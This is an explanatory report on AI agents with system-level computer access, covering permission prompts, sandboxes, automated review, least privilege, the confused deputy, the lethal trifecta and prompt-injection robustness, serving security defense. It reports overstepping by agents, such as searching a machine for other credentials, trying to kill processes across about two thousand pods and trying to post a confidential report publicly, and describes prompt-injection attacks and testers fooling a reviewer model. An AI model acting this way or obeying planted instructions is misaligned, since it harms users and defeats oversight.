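# Giving AI agents access to a whole computer: productivity gains, security risks and the cost of oversight

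## From chat windows to agents that act on the computer

An AI agent is a language model connected to tools, so it can act as well as write answers. The tools can be as narrow as a web search or as broad as the command line of the user's machine. Since 2025, software companies and open-source developers have released agents that read a user's files, run programs, use logged-in accounts and work for hours without a person approving each step. An agent has system-level access when it has most or all of the user's rights on a machine.

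System-level access saves the user a lot of copying, pasting and waiting. It also lets an agent delete, change or send anything the user can, even though the agent sometimes makes mistakes and outsiders can sometimes mislead it. Vendors have built several ways to limit or check what an agent does, but most of them take up some of the time saved. Anyone who installs an agent therefore has to decide how much access to grant, and who or what should monitor how the agent uses it.

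### The agent loop

A language model only produces text, so it cannot open a file or start a program by itself. In an agent, ordinary software called a harness turns some of that text into actions. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how the model and harness work together in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent.

The harness assembles a prompt containing the user's request, standing instructions, a list of the available tools and a few facts about the machine, such as the current folder. The model processes the prompt and returns either a final message to the user or a tool call, which is a request for one action, such as running a command. If it returns a tool call, the harness carries it out, adds the output to the end of the prompt and sends the prompt to the model again. This repeats until the model returns a message with no tool call, and control goes back to the user.

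A single request can set off hundreds of tool calls. Each one adds text to the conversation, so a long job can fill the context window, the maximum amount of text a model can process at once. When the conversation passes a set length, Codex replaces it with a shorter version, so after a few hours of work the model may no longer have the exact wording of the user's first instructions.

The model only requests actions, and the harness executes them. Most methods of supervision operate between the request and its execution.

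### One failing test, fixed twice

Suppose an online shop ships orders of $50 or more for free, but a test shows that the program charges postage on an order of exactly $50. The programmer copies the error message and the relevant function into a chat window. The model replies that the code checks for "more than 50" instead of "50 or more", and writes a corrected line. The programmer pastes the line into the file, reruns the test and reports the result. That makes four handoffs, or steps where the work waits for the user to act.

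Now suppose the test still fails because a second file, which the model was not given, subtracts a discount before the comparison. Each further attempt adds three handoffs, because the user has to paste in the new code, rerun the test and report the result. A fix that takes *n* attempts requires 3*n* + 1 handoffs, so three attempts require ten.

With a shell, the program that runs typed commands, the agent can do all of this itself. The user writes that the free-shipping test fails. The agent runs the test, finds the function, edits it, reruns the test, gets the second failure, searches the project for other code that touches the price, edits that too and runs the test again. The user only has to make the request and read the final message, however many attempts the agent makes. The model may well make the same wrong first guess as in the chat window, but it gets the error back within seconds.

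Agents that act on the computer remove three kinds of friction found in chat windows. First, a chat model has only what the user pastes, and the user may not know that another file matters. Second, it makes no progress while the programmer is away. Third, without tools it cannot check whether its own fix works, so every answer is untested until somebody runs it. Assistants that complete code inside an editor remove some of the copying but typically leave the running and checking to the programmer.

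The example favors agents because a test shows clearly whether each attempt worked. No test can check a letter to a difficult client, so there an agent mostly saves the user the copying. The count also assumes that the agent needs no approval. If it may read freely but must ask before each edit and each command, three attempts require seven approvals: one for the first test run, then one edit and one rerun per attempt. The request and the final message bring the total to nine handoffs, compared with ten in the chat window. Pressing a key to approve is much less work than copying an error message, but the user still has to stay at the computer.

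### What an ordinary user account exposes

Desktop operating systems put their strongest boundaries between user accounts and much weaker ones between the programs that one person runs. *I don't want AI agents controlling my laptop* (Alpert, 2025) points out that nearly everyone does all their work under a single account. An agent started from that account has the account's permissions unless something restricts them. How much this exposes depends on the kind of access the agent has, which ranges roughly from reading files up to controlling the screen.

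Reading files can expose private data even though it changes nothing on the disk. Fixing the failing test requires only the project folder, but the same account can usually also read the owner's documents and photos, as well as data that few people think of as files. Anthropic's *Permission modes*, a manual page for its coding agent Claude Code, lists SSH keys (which log in to other machines), cloud credentials, browser profiles and the history of past commands among sensitive local data. The loop adds whatever a tool reads to the next prompt, so the contents usually go to the servers that run the model.

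If an agent can edit only one project, most of the damage it can do stays inside that project's folder. Version control, the system in which programmers keep earlier copies of their code, can undo much of that damage, but it can't restore changes that nobody had recorded. But some project files run on their own later. For example, a script in the hidden .git folder can run whenever the programmer records a new version. Claude Code has special rules for writing to such places. According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, Codex makes the .git folder read-only by default.

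Letting an agent run commands is the big step, because a command normally has the user's rights. An agent with an unrestricted shell can already read and edit files far beyond the project. It can also find API keys, which programs use as passwords with one another. Alpert mentions having left some in her machine's environment variables, settings that programs started there can usually read. Small mistakes can also do great harm. For example, if a cleanup script deletes everything under a folder whose name is stored in a variable, and that variable is empty, the deletion starts from the root of the disk. Claude Code checks for such deletions and holds them back, but Anthropic warns that the check can miss some.

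Network access lets the agent install libraries and read documentation. It also means that anything the agent has read could leak, and that code from outside could run with the user's permissions.

Giving an agent access to logged-in accounts extends the exposure beyond the machine to mail, calendars, shared drives and shops, and nobody can reliably take back an email or a payment. Products can divide this access more finely than a shell can. For example, the settings described in OpenAI's *Managing app permissions in ChatGPT* determine when ChatGPT may read from a connected account and when it may act in it.

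Screen control is the broadest kind of access because the agent uses the mouse and keyboard as a person would and needs no special connection to each program. TechFinitive's *Should you hand control of your computer to ChatGPT Work?* tested the setting that lets ChatGPT use "any app" on a Mac. ChatGPT operated Spotify, Adobe InDesign, Keynote and the Mac App Store. It took two and a half minutes to open a blank magazine page in InDesign, longer than a competent person would need, but it made a complete mock cover in ten minutes, which the reviewer thought a human designer would struggle to match.

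Access at one of these levels can give an agent access at another. A shell with network access and a readable browser profile may already be enough to get into the user's accounts. Alpert complains that desktop systems offer no good way to grant access to everything except the password manager, the bank and a few credential files. To exclude sensitive items, users have to know where they all are, and most users don't.

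Agents that read outside material are also exposed to prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions in that material to make the agent act on the attacker's behalf. *Security of OpenClaw Agents* (Wang, Ba and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent asked to summarize a webpage that contains hidden instructions to disclose other information from the agent's context. The attacker doesn't need direct access to the user's computer, and can use an email or a shared document instead of a webpage.

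Planted text can misdirect an agent because, in the agent loop, the harness puts tool output into the same prompt as the user's request, and the model processes both as text. Codex labels the parts of a prompt by role to tell the model how much weight to give them. But the labels only guide the model, and a model that mistakes planted text for part of the task may act on it.

### Four ways of supervising an agent

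The oldest safeguard is the permission prompt, a request that the user approve one action before it runs. In Claude Code's Manual mode, the agent asks before most actions that edit files, run commands or reach the network. Another mode accepts edits in the project folder without asking, so that the user can review them all afterwards, and a planning mode blocks edits until the user approves a written plan. Users can also set rules that permanently approve a particular command.

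Approval prompts are meant to put a person in charge of every decision, but people who click "approve" many times in a row stop paying close attention, which Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes as approval fatigue. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of Claude Code's prompts. Prompts also bring back waiting. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues at OpenAI (2026) write in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* that stopping for approval often makes long background sessions impossible.

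A sandbox is an enclosed environment that limits which files, networks and credentials an agent can reach, without anyone having to approve each action. In Codex, the operating system enforces these limits, so a forbidden write fails regardless of why the model tried it. The usual setting lets commands write only in the project folder and temporary folders, and turns off network access. A cloud machine can serve the same purpose on a larger scale. In OpenAI's cloud, Codex runs in a separate container with no access to the user's computer, and the system removes any configured secrets before the agent starts.

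Files inside the sandbox are still exposed. Anthropic notes that a sandboxed command can still delete the folder it works in. Tools can also run outside the sandbox. Bolin explains that Codex's sandbox covers the shell that comes with the product, while tools the user adds from other suppliers have to enforce their own limits. Users may therefore wrongly assume that the sandbox covers a connector they have added.

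In automated review, a second model allows or blocks actions in place of the user. OpenAI and Anthropic have built it differently. OpenAI's Codex runs actions in a sandbox, and the reviewing agent judges only requests to go beyond it. Trębacz and colleagues illustrate this with 10,000 actions from internal use, of which 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox and 720 went to the reviewer instead of interrupting a person.

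Claude Code's version, auto mode, works with or without a sandbox. The program first applies the user's rules. It then allows most read-only actions and most edits in the project folder, and sends nearly everything else to the reviewing model. That model looks at the user's messages and the requested actions. When Claude Code itself sends the review request, it removes what the tools returned, so hostile text in a webpage cannot reach the reviewer directly. After three blocked actions in a row, or twenty in a session, the program goes back to asking the user.

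The reviewer in auto mode also considers limits the user states in conversation, such as an instruction not to publish anything yet. It rereads the conversation at each check, so a limit can be lost if the harness has shortened the conversation and removed the message that stated it. Anthropic therefore recommends a fixed rule for any limit that must hold. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI presents automated review as a guarantee. Trębacz and colleagues report that testers at OpenAI misled the company's reviewer into approving commands it should have stopped.

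In bypass mode the agent acts without permission prompts. Claude Code's command-line option for it is called "dangerously skip permissions", Codex accepts the shorter "yolo", and the ChatGPT app calls its setting "full access". Full access in Codex removes the sandbox as well as the approvals, while Claude Code in bypass mode still obeys rules that forbid particular actions and, by default, holds back deletions it recognizes as catastrophic. Anthropic advises using bypass mode only in isolated environments because the mode offers no protection against prompt injection. OpenAI marks full access as not recommended.

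An agent can run without approval prompts and still be restricted. A user can tell Codex never to ask for approval and leave the sandbox on. Codex then works without interrupting the user, which looks the same on the screen as full access, but it can do only what the sandbox allows.

### Products and their defaults

The chat assistants that spread after ChatGPT's release in late 2022 mostly answered in text, and users had to act on the answers themselves. The first agents for the general public worked in the browser. ITPro's *OpenAI unveils its Operator agent to help users automate tasks* reports that OpenAI's Operator, a research preview from January 2025, could handle web tasks but had trouble with slideshows and calendars, and that OpenAI trained it to hand control to the user at critical points such as entering a password.

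Coding agents moved onto the user's own machine. According to Sawers, in *Claude Code gets 'auto mode' to cut approval fatigue*, Claude Code came out in February 2025 and at first asked for approval of every file change and shell command. OpenAI launched the command-line version of Codex that April. For everyday errands, OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT agent* (July 2025) presents an agent that works on its own computer rather than the user's and asks the user to log in to websites when necessary.

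OpenClaw brought system-level access to a wider public. The open-source agent, previously called ClawdBot and Moltbot, was first released in November 2025 and spread quickly in early 2026. Wang and colleagues report that it had more than 330,000 stars on the code-sharing site GitHub. OpenClaw runs continuously, often on the owner's computer. It keeps a long-term memory, takes requests through messaging apps such as WhatsApp and Telegram, and can use models from several companies. According to Krebs on Security (2026), it is most useful with "complete access to your digital life". Many owners installed it on personal laptops without isolation, and security researchers soon documented the consequences.

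The established vendors spent 2026 replacing the human approver. Anthropic introduced auto mode in March, and OpenAI released Codex's automated review in April. On August 14 Anthropic made auto mode the default for new Claude Code sessions on its individual and team subscriptions, and in October it announced the same default for new sessions in most of its other Claude apps on those subscriptions. By late November the default covered Claude Code sessions in the terminal and VS Code on every plan, although some organizations with special rules for health data still start in Manual mode.

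OpenAI's defaults have been more conservative. As of May 2026, Codex worked freely inside the project folder but asked the user before writing elsewhere or using the network. It recommended read-only access for folders without version control. In July, after OpenAI merged the Codex and ChatGPT apps, TechFinitive found the new app set to the most cautious of its three permission levels. The reviewer found the stream of permission requests almost irritating but still preferred it to full access.

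Meta released Muse, a personal agent for consumers, in September 2026. Muse runs on a virtual machine in Meta's cloud, a computer simulated in software that holds the agent and one user's data. A second agent, Sentinel, runs on the same machine. According to Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* (2026), Sentinel allows each action Muse proposes, blocks it or passes it to the user. The design in Meta's *Introducing Muse* (2026) therefore combines a sandbox, automated review and permission prompts. Muse can also use stored passwords without reading them.

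| Product | Where the agent works | What happens by default |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, November 2026 | The user's machine | A second model reviews most commands and network use; most reading and project edits go ahead |
| Codex command line, May 2026 | The user's machine, in a sandbox | The agent works freely in the project folder and asks the user before going beyond it |
| ChatGPT desktop app, July 2026 | The user's machine | The agent works freely in its own workspace and asks the user about anything else |
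| Muse, September 2026 | A virtual machine in Meta's cloud | Sentinel reviews actions that reach the internet; the user approves emails and purchases |

OpenAI answered on September 29 with Dots, which its announcement, *Introducing dots*, calls "always-on agents". Each Dot has its own cloud computer, and users can reach it through ChatGPT, text messages, Slack or Teams. Dots can connect to more than 4,000 apps, according to the Japanese version of the announcement, *dots のご紹介* (2026).

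Moving the agent to a rented computer protects the files on the user's laptop, and a mistaken deletion on the rented machine does much less harm. But a personal agent is of little use on an empty machine, so people connect their mail, calendars and payment methods to it. The main risk is then to their accounts rather than their files. Muse users can choose whether the agent may only read their mail or also send it. For those who want to give it even less access, *How to set up a dedicated email address for your Muse* (Bell, 2026) explains how to pass it particular messages without opening the whole inbox to it.

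## Why the same access brings both the gain and the risk

The next two subsections use simple arithmetic to compare the time an agent's access saves with the losses it can cause. The times and dollar amounts are illustrations, not measurements.

### What interruptions cost

A person who hands a task to an agent spends time on specifying the task, answering the agent's interruptions and checking the result:

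*person's time = specifying + (number of interruptions × time per interruption) + checking*

Suppose a person spends 10 minutes specifying a task and 20 minutes checking the result. If the agent also asks for 200 approvals, at 10 seconds each, the approvals add 33 minutes, bringing the person's total from 30 minutes to 63. If the task would take two hours without AI, the time savings factor (the time without AI divided by the person's time with it) drops from 4 to 1.9.

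Anthropic writes that developers face dozens or hundreds of important security decisions a day from permission prompts, so two hundred approvals would be a lot for one task but not for a day.

The formula counts the time a person spends attending to the agent but leaves out the time the agent spends waiting for the person. If an agent asks for approval three minutes into the user's lunch hour, it waits 57 minutes for an answer that takes ten seconds to give. The problem grows when one person runs several agents. Vorwerck (2026) argues in *Running auto mode in production* that reviewing every command becomes the bottleneck once sessions last for hours or run in parallel.

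The parts of the formula also affect one another. A user who approves each prompt in two seconds gets through 200 of them in under seven minutes, but two seconds is rarely enough to judge a shell command, so most of the protection is lost. Removing the prompts can also make checking slower, because a user who comes back after three hours has to work out what the agent changed, which they would roughly know if they had approved each step. In the example, removing the approvals saves time only if it adds less than 33 minutes to the checking.

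### Weighing the gain against a possible loss

Suppose that access saves a user $100 a day, and that an agent wiping the disk causes $20,000 of damage. The expected daily loss is the chance of a wipe multiplied by the damage, so it cancels out the gain when the daily chance reaches 100 ÷ 20,000, or 0.5%, which is one wipe in 200 working days. If good backups cut the damage to $500, the break-even chance rises to 20%, or one wipe every working week. In this example, backups let the user tolerate forty times as many wipes, though they don't make the agent more reliable.

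Users can't easily tell from their own experience whether the gain from full access outweighs the risk. If the chance of a wipe is 0.5% a day, 74% of users would get through 60 working days without one, and would probably conclude that full access had worked well for them. Over a working year of 250 days, 71% would have at least one wipe.

The same method can show whether a safeguard is worth its cost. If the user's time is worth $60 an hour, 33 minutes of approvals cost $33 a day. When the expected loss is $100 a day, the approvals are worth it only if they prevent at least a third of the wipes. With the backups in place, the same 0.5% chance of a wipe gives an expected loss of only $2.50 a day, so the approvals would cost more than they saved even if they prevented every wipe.

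This model leaves out several things, and most of them make access look safer than it is. For example, it includes only the user's own losses, but on a shared system the person who saves time by granting access may not be the one who loses work. Anthropic describes a long internal session in which Claude tried to kill processes across roughly two thousand pods, the units in which programs run on a computing cluster. Claude had also queued deletions that would have destroyed training jobs running on hundreds of GPUs. Auto mode blocked the commands.

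The $500 figure also applies only to deletions. A backup restores a lost file, but it doesn't help once a stranger has a copy. The user can replace a stolen API key, but has no similar fix for a leaked medical record.

In the model, each user's accident is also separate from everyone else's. With 10,000 users and a daily chance of 0.5%, that would mean about 50 wiped machines a day. If a faulty update instead wiped all 10,000 machines on one day in 200, the average would be the same, but recovery would be much harder. A hostile webpage read by thousands of agents could have a similar effect.

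Giving an agent more access increases what an attacker can gain by hijacking it. Because attackers choose their targets, the chance of an attack is likely to rise along with the possible loss.

### Least privilege

Computer scientists were working on the problem of programs with too much access long before language models existed. *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) set out the principle of least privilege, which says that every program and user should have only the privileges the job requires. The principle's main purpose is to limit the damage from accidents and errors, so it applies even when nobody is attacking. It also makes misuse easier to investigate, because fewer programs could have been responsible.

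Least privilege is one of eight design principles in the paper, and some of the others also fit agents well. Under "fail-safe defaults", a program starts with no access and is given what it needs. If the designer forgets something, the program fails and somebody notices. If the designer instead grants everything and lists the exceptions, a forgotten exception leaves the program with access it shouldn't have, possibly for years. Alpert wants to share everything on a laptop except a few sensitive items, which would require a list of exceptions.

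"Complete mediation" means checking every access and being skeptical of shortcuts that reuse an earlier answer, such as a rule that permanently approves a command. "Psychological acceptability" means that protection must be easy enough for people to use correctly and routinely, and 200 prompts probably don't meet that standard. Saltzer and Schroeder didn't consider any of the principles absolute, but they thought designers should look into a violation as a sign of possible trouble.

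Least privilege is hard to apply to agents because nobody knows in advance what a job will require. In the example of the failing free-shipping test, a careful user might have given the agent only the file that calculates postage. But part of the fault was in a second file, which the agent found because it could search the whole project. An administrator can list the files a payroll program needs because it does the same job every month, but an agent's job changes with every request, so the simplest way to avoid blocking it is to give it access to everything.

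According to the 2026 survey *LLM agents security duality*, an agent's minor deviation from the user's instructions can lead to data access, code execution or a financial transaction, and permissions that are broader than the task requires or that outlast it make this worse.

### The confused deputy

Least privilege limits how much authority a program has, but a program can still use the authority it needs on behalf of the wrong person. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) describes how this happened at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers.

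Tymshare's staff had given a compiler, a program that translates code, permission to write in the system folder where it was stored, so that it could keep statistics there. The company's billing file was in the same folder. Anyone who ran the compiler could name a file to receive debugging output, and one user named the billing file. Because the compiler had permission to write in that folder, the operating system let it overwrite the billing file.

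Hardy concluded that the compiler had authority from two sources, the people who installed it and the person running it, and no way to keep the two separate. Its code had been correct until somebody added the extra permission. Checking for the name of the billing file wouldn't have solved the problem, since the folder held other sensitive files too. Tymshare added a way for programs to choose between their two authorities, but some programs soon needed more than two.

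Hardy's preferred solution was the capability, an unforgeable token that both identifies a file and authorizes its use. A user who wants debugging output gives the compiler a token for the file that should receive it. Users without a token for the billing file can't make the compiler write there, even if they know the file's name. Hardy doesn't say whether the user at Tymshare meant any harm, and the argument holds either way.

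An agent is a deputy of this kind because it has the user's authority and reads text written by other people. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) gives an example in which a user asks an agent to summarize the invoices in an inbox. One message contains text requesting a payment. The agent passes the request to a second agent that handles finance, but doesn't pass on the limit that the task was read-only. The payment service accepts the order because the second agent has a valid credential, and the service has no way to check whether the request came from a stranger's email.

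The problem is harder with agents than it was at Tymshare. The compiler followed fixed rules, whereas an agent's decision depends on the wording of its prompt and can vary from one run to the next. The authority may also pass through several agents and services before anyone uses it. The hostile request can be an ordinary sentence in a document, rather than a file name typed in the right place.

Capabilities still help. If the agent in the invoice example holds a token that only permits reading invoices, the payment fails regardless of what the email contains. *DelegateGuard* (2026) proves that narrowing authority this way contains several kinds of attack, including attempts to send data to a destination outside the task. But it also proves that a monitor that checks only permissions, and not the content or quantity of what the agent sends, can't stop a leak through a channel that the task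 may use and an outsider can see. For example, an agent allowed to answer one customer could include another customer's address in the reply.

### The lethal trifecta and the Rule of Two

For one common type of attack, users can apply a simpler test. Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, lists three conditions that together allow an attacker to steal a user's data:

- The agent has access to private data.
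- It reads content that an attacker could have written.
- It can send information out.

Simon Willison, who coined the term "prompt injection", argues that users should never give an agent private data, untrusted content and a way to send data out all at once. An attacker needs all three to steal data, reaching the agent through the untrusted content and then having it send the private data out.

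The third condition is easy to meet by accident. An agent can send data out by loading an image or offering the user a link, because the web address can contain the stolen text. A single tool can also meet all three conditions. Willison's example is a GitHub connector that could read issues posted by anyone, open private code and publish changes. He reports that vendors promptly fixed almost all such holes in their own products, usually by blocking the route the data would take out. They can't do that for users who combine tools from several vendors.

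Stopping an agent from sending data out usually reduces its usefulness much less than removing its access to private data or outside content, according to Willison's running notes, *30 posts tagged “lethal-trifecta”*. OpenAI took this approach in June 2026 with Lockdown Mode, an optional ChatGPT setting that limits outgoing network requests by fixed rules. Planted instructions can still distort ChatGPT's answers in this mode. OpenAI's security chief said it trades some functionality for safety and is meant for people at elevated risk.

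The trifecta covers only theft. An attacker who makes an agent delete a folder or buy something needn't receive any data. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) therefore broadens the third condition. Until researchers can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, an agent should have no more than two of these properties in one session:

- It can process untrustworthy inputs.
- It can access sensitive systems or private data.
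- It can change something or communicate externally.

An agent that needs all of them shouldn't work without a person's approval or "another reliable means of validation". Meta's Muse has all of them when the user lets it read and send mail, so it relies on Sentinel and the user's approvals to meet this requirement.

The idea came partly from the browser project Chromium. Chromium's *The Rule of Two* says code should do at most two of three things: process untrustworthy input, use a language prone to memory errors, and run without a sandbox. Like Meta's version, it is meant to keep the attacks that get through from doing serious damage.

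Meta illustrates the rule with an email assistant that receives a spam message with instructions to forward the inbox. The designer could let the assistant read only mail from trusted senders, run it in an environment with no real data, or require a person to check each draft before it is sent. An agent can also change its permissions during a session. For example, it might browse the web first, then lose the ability to communicate before it opens internal systems.

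Meta's original diagram labeled every combination of two properties "safe". Willison objected in his series *Prompt injection* (2025) that an agent which reads hostile text and can change things may do harm even if it has no private data. Mick Ayzenberg, a security researcher at Meta, replied that under the rule, any system that matters counts as sensitive, so an agent without sensitive access could change things only somewhere like a sealed test environment. Meta still replaced "safe" with "lower risk". Ayzenberg's argument supports the rule, but it also means users must judge correctly which of their systems matter.

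### How one laptop meets every condition

An agent that fixes the free-shipping test with system-level access can easily meet every condition in these arguments. Suppose the repair requires a newer version of a code library. The agent looks up the library's instructions online, downloads the new version, edits the project and runs the test.

The instructions are untrusted content because a stranger wrote them. The user's account contains private data, including keys and browser profiles that have nothing to do with postage. The network connection that fetches the library can also send data out, and the shell can change or delete files. The agent therefore meets all the conditions of the trifecta and the Rule of Two. It has far more access than the repair requires, which violates least privilege. The stranger's text also enters the same prompt as the user's request, so the agent is vulnerable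 to the confused deputy problem.

The same features let the agent find the second faulty file, read up on the new library and confirm the repair. If the user removes any of these features, the agent becomes safer but has to hand some of the work back to the user.

The user could in principle keep the useful access and remove the rest, but that is laborious on an ordinary laptop. Alpert suggests that companies give agents their own credentials, with fewer permissions than the employee who starts them has. This would separate the two sources of authority roughly as Hardy wanted.

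Some of the risk comes from how developers have built the agents, and they could fix it. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues, 2026) examines OpenClaw and three similar agents, including one designed for security and one that runs inside a protective wrapper. All four put trusted and untrusted data into one shared context. They also enforced file-access limits at the same privilege level as the code that processes incoming text, so a fault in that code could affect the limits. Pirch and colleagues conclude that some of what these agents do is insecure by design, but that established operating-system methods could mitigate many of the weaknesses. They left out coding agents because vendors control those more tightly, so the results don't directly apply to Claude Code or Codex.

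### Four causes of a dangerous action

The trifecta and the Rule of Two deal with attackers, but an agent can also do damage when no attacker is involved. Anthropic gives four reasons why an agent might take a dangerous action.

An overeager agent understands the goal but goes further than the user authorized. Anthropic describes an agent that hit a login error during a task and, without asking for permission, searched the machine's settings and configuration files for other keys it could use. This behavior is hard to detect because each step looks like sensible problem-solving.

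An agent makes an honest mistake when it misjudges what its action will affect, for example by treating a shared database as a test copy. In one case from Anthropic's records, a user wrote "cancel my job", and the agent tried to cancel the job with the most similar name, even though that job could have been someone else's.

The other two causes are prompt injection and a misaligned model, which pursues a goal of its own. Anthropic tests every model for misalignment before release, but its description of auto mode's design said it didn't "currently see this in practice". Anthropic tuned the reviewing model to catch overeager actions and honest mistakes because the company has real examples of those. Blocking the action works against all four causes if the reviewer recognizes the danger.

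| Cause | Least privilege | Confused deputy | Lethal trifecta | Rule of Two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overeager action | Limits the damage | Partly | No | No |
| Honest mistake | Limits the damage | Partly | No | No |
| Prompt injection | Limits the damage | Yes | Data theft only | Theft and harmful changes |
| Misaligned model | Limits the damage | No | No | No |

Least privilege, which means giving an agent only the access its task requires, is the only safeguard that applies to every cause of damage, because an agent can't delete a file it can't access, whatever the reason. But it can't protect what the agent needs for the task. An agent that has to edit a customer database can still ruin it.

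Hardy's argument applies to some accidents as well as attacks. The agent that searched for other keys was about to use authority that someone had granted for a different purpose. And if the user had needed to hand over a token for a particular job, the request "cancel my job" couldn't have affected a colleague's job. A misaligned model is a different problem, since it could knowingly misuse authority that the user had correctly given it.

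An agent can comply with the Rule of Two and still be dangerous. One of Meta's examples is a coding agent that may change production systems as long as it reads only material from trusted authors. This protects it against planted instructions, but production systems are also where an overeager action or a mistake would do the most harm. Meta acknowledges that the rule doesn't cover agents' mistakes or excessive privileges, and presents it as a supplement to least privilege.

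For the same reason, it matters which condition is removed. Removing untrusted content protects the user only against prompt injection. Cutting off outgoing communication also stops an overeager agent from publishing a confidential report. In one such case described by Anthropic, an upload to an internal drive failed and Claude tried to put the report on a public code-sharing site instead, but auto mode blocked the attempt.

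### Whether better models make these arguments obsolete

Meta's rule applies only until researchers can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection. Some people at Anthropic think that time has come. Thariq Shihipar, who works on Claude Code, wrote that the company should have called its August 2026 article on auto mode "defeating the lethal trifecta". In a test that Anthropic commissioned from Trajectory Labs, none of 720 injection attempts succeeded against its newest models in auto mode. Even without safeguards, an average of only 0.09% succeeded, so much of the resistance comes from the models themselves. If that rate holds in ordinary use, users may lose more than they gain by giving up the web or the inbox to avoid the trifecta.

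A theoretical result points the other way. Pant, Lohani and Kumar (2026), in *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models*, prove that perfect prevention is impossible as long as a model processes instructions and outside text in the same way and nothing else enforces a separation. One step of the proof concerns an ideal detector that looks at one of the model's internal representations and guesses whether it came from trusted or untrusted text. If both are equally likely, its lowest possible error rate is

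½ × (1 − TV),

where TV, the total variation distance, measures how different the two kinds of representation are, from 0 (identical) to 1 (no overlap). At a distance of 0.98, even the best detector is wrong 1% of the time. It can be perfect only if the two never overlap. At the input they always do, because words such as "write" and "help" occur in both kinds of text.

The theorem rules out a guarantee from the model alone, but under the loss model, the risk only has to be low enough. Pant and colleagues give no attack rate, so successful attacks could be possible but extremely rare. They also assume, but don't prove, some overlap between representations deeper in the model, where the surrounding text has influenced them. And the theorem doesn't apply if a program outside the model decides whether an action may go ahead.

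The acceptable failure rate depends on how persistent the attacker is. Willison argues that in security "99% is a failing grade", because attackers look for the 1% that works. If each attempt has a 1% chance of success and the attempts are independent, an attacker who tries 100 times has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. Accidents aren't aimed at weak points, so a failure rate that is acceptable for mistakes may be far too high for attacks.

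The 720 attempts aren't conclusive either. When independent trials produce no failures, the true failure rate could still be as high as about three divided by the number of trials, at 95% confidence, which is 0.4% for 720 trials. But Trajectory Labs ran 72 scenarios ten times each, and repeats of one scenario are probably not independent. If each scenario counts once, the limit is about 4%. The testers had also optimized their attacks against an older model, Claude Opus 4.7, so the newer models never faced attacks designed for them.

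Attacks designed for a particular defense can be much more effective than fixed ones. *The Attacker Moves Second*, a 2025 paper by Nasr, Carlini and colleagues that Willison summarizes, tested 12 published defenses against attackers who could keep adjusting their methods. The attackers got past all 12, and past most of them more than 90% of the time, although the originally reported attack success rates were near zero for most of the defenses. Those defenses are older than Anthropic's, but the result shows why tests with fixed attacks are weak evidence. Willison accepts that auto mode is better than asking people to approve everything, but he wants more independent confirmation that it resists injection and would still rather run agents where they can't reach anything harmful.

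General progress in models doesn't reliably make them more robust to injection either. In *INFUSE* (2026), a benchmark of injection attacks, GPT-5 was compromised about three times as often as the smaller GPT-5-Nano. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026), which analyzes a large public competition, finds that a model's family and training affect its robustness more than its general ability does. Even the more robust models kept failing as attackers continued. Both results are compatible with Anthropic's and suggest that a company can train a model to resist injection, but that users shouldn't assume a newer or more capable model is safer.

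Better models also don't affect all four causes equally. A better model should misjudge the effects of its actions less often, but an overeager or misaligned one may become more dangerous as it gets better at finding ways around obstacles. People are also likely to give a more reliable agent more to do. If a new model makes serious errors a tenth as often but its user connects accounts worth ten times as much, the expected loss stays the same.

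Better models make the trifecta and the Rule of Two less absolute, but they don't replace least privilege. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (2025) treats training and privilege controls as complementary defenses, with training protecting the model's decisions and privilege controls protecting the boundary between the agent and its tools. Fixed controls take careful work to specify, but they hold even when the model makes the wrong decision.

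To settle the dispute, independent testers would have to adapt their attacks to the exact model and reviewer in use, and report how the number of successes grows with the number of attempts. If successes stopped growing after an early period, that would support Anthropic's view, while a steady rise would support Willison's. Records from ordinary use would also help if they included the number of sessions as well as losses, and separated attacks from mistakes.

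The loss model can be used to estimate how much testing this might take. If a leak would cost $1 million and access saves $100 a day, the daily chance of a leak has to stay below 1 in 10,000. Testers would need about 30,000 independent days of realistic use, including attacks, without a leak to show that with 95% confidence. For a user whose worst case is a $500 repair, 15 such days would be enough.

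## Controlled experiments on productivity

Whether full access is worth its risks depends partly on how much time it saves. Experiments can measure this better than users' impressions can, because researchers randomly choose which people or tasks get a tool. When users choose, those who pick an agent may also be more skilled or have easier work.

Most early trials tested assistants that complete code or answer questions. *From Determinism to Delegation* (2026) summarizes three field experiments with 4,867 developers in which an assistant raised the number of completed tasks by 26%. Far fewer trials have compared an assistant with an agent that can run commands.

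### An assistant and an agent on the same kinds of task

*Code with Me or for Me?* (Chen, Talwalkar and colleagues, 2025) reports the most direct comparison. In April and May 2025, 20 students each spent 40 minutes with GitHub Copilot, an assistant that completes code and answers questions inside an editor, and 40 minutes with OpenHands, an agent that edits files, browses the web and runs commands by itself. They used the two tools in random order. All the students used Copilot at least once a week and none had used a coding agent before, so inexperience may have lowered the agent's results.

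Each student did the same kind of task with both tools. Some gathered data from the web and analyzed it, some added a feature to the charting library matplotlib, and others fixed a bug in an existing project. The data tasks and bug fixes came from benchmark problems that OpenHands had failed to solve alone, so students probably had to contribute something themselves.

Students completed 25% of the tasks correctly with Copilot (5 of 20) and 60% with OpenHands (12 of 20). The success rate was 35 percentage points higher with OpenHands, more than double, although Chen and colleagues call this a 35% increase. The difference is statistically significant (p = 0.02), but the standard errors of 10 and 11 points suggest that the true difference could be anywhere between about 6 and 64 points.

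Students who got a task right also spent less of their own time on it with OpenHands, an average of 12.5 minutes compared with 25.1 with Copilot. These averages leave out everyone who failed, so the Copilot figure probably comes from only five people. Chen and colleagues report a p-value of 0.01, but a rough interval calculated from the standard errors alone (2.8 and 6.2 minutes) runs from about zero to 26 minutes saved.

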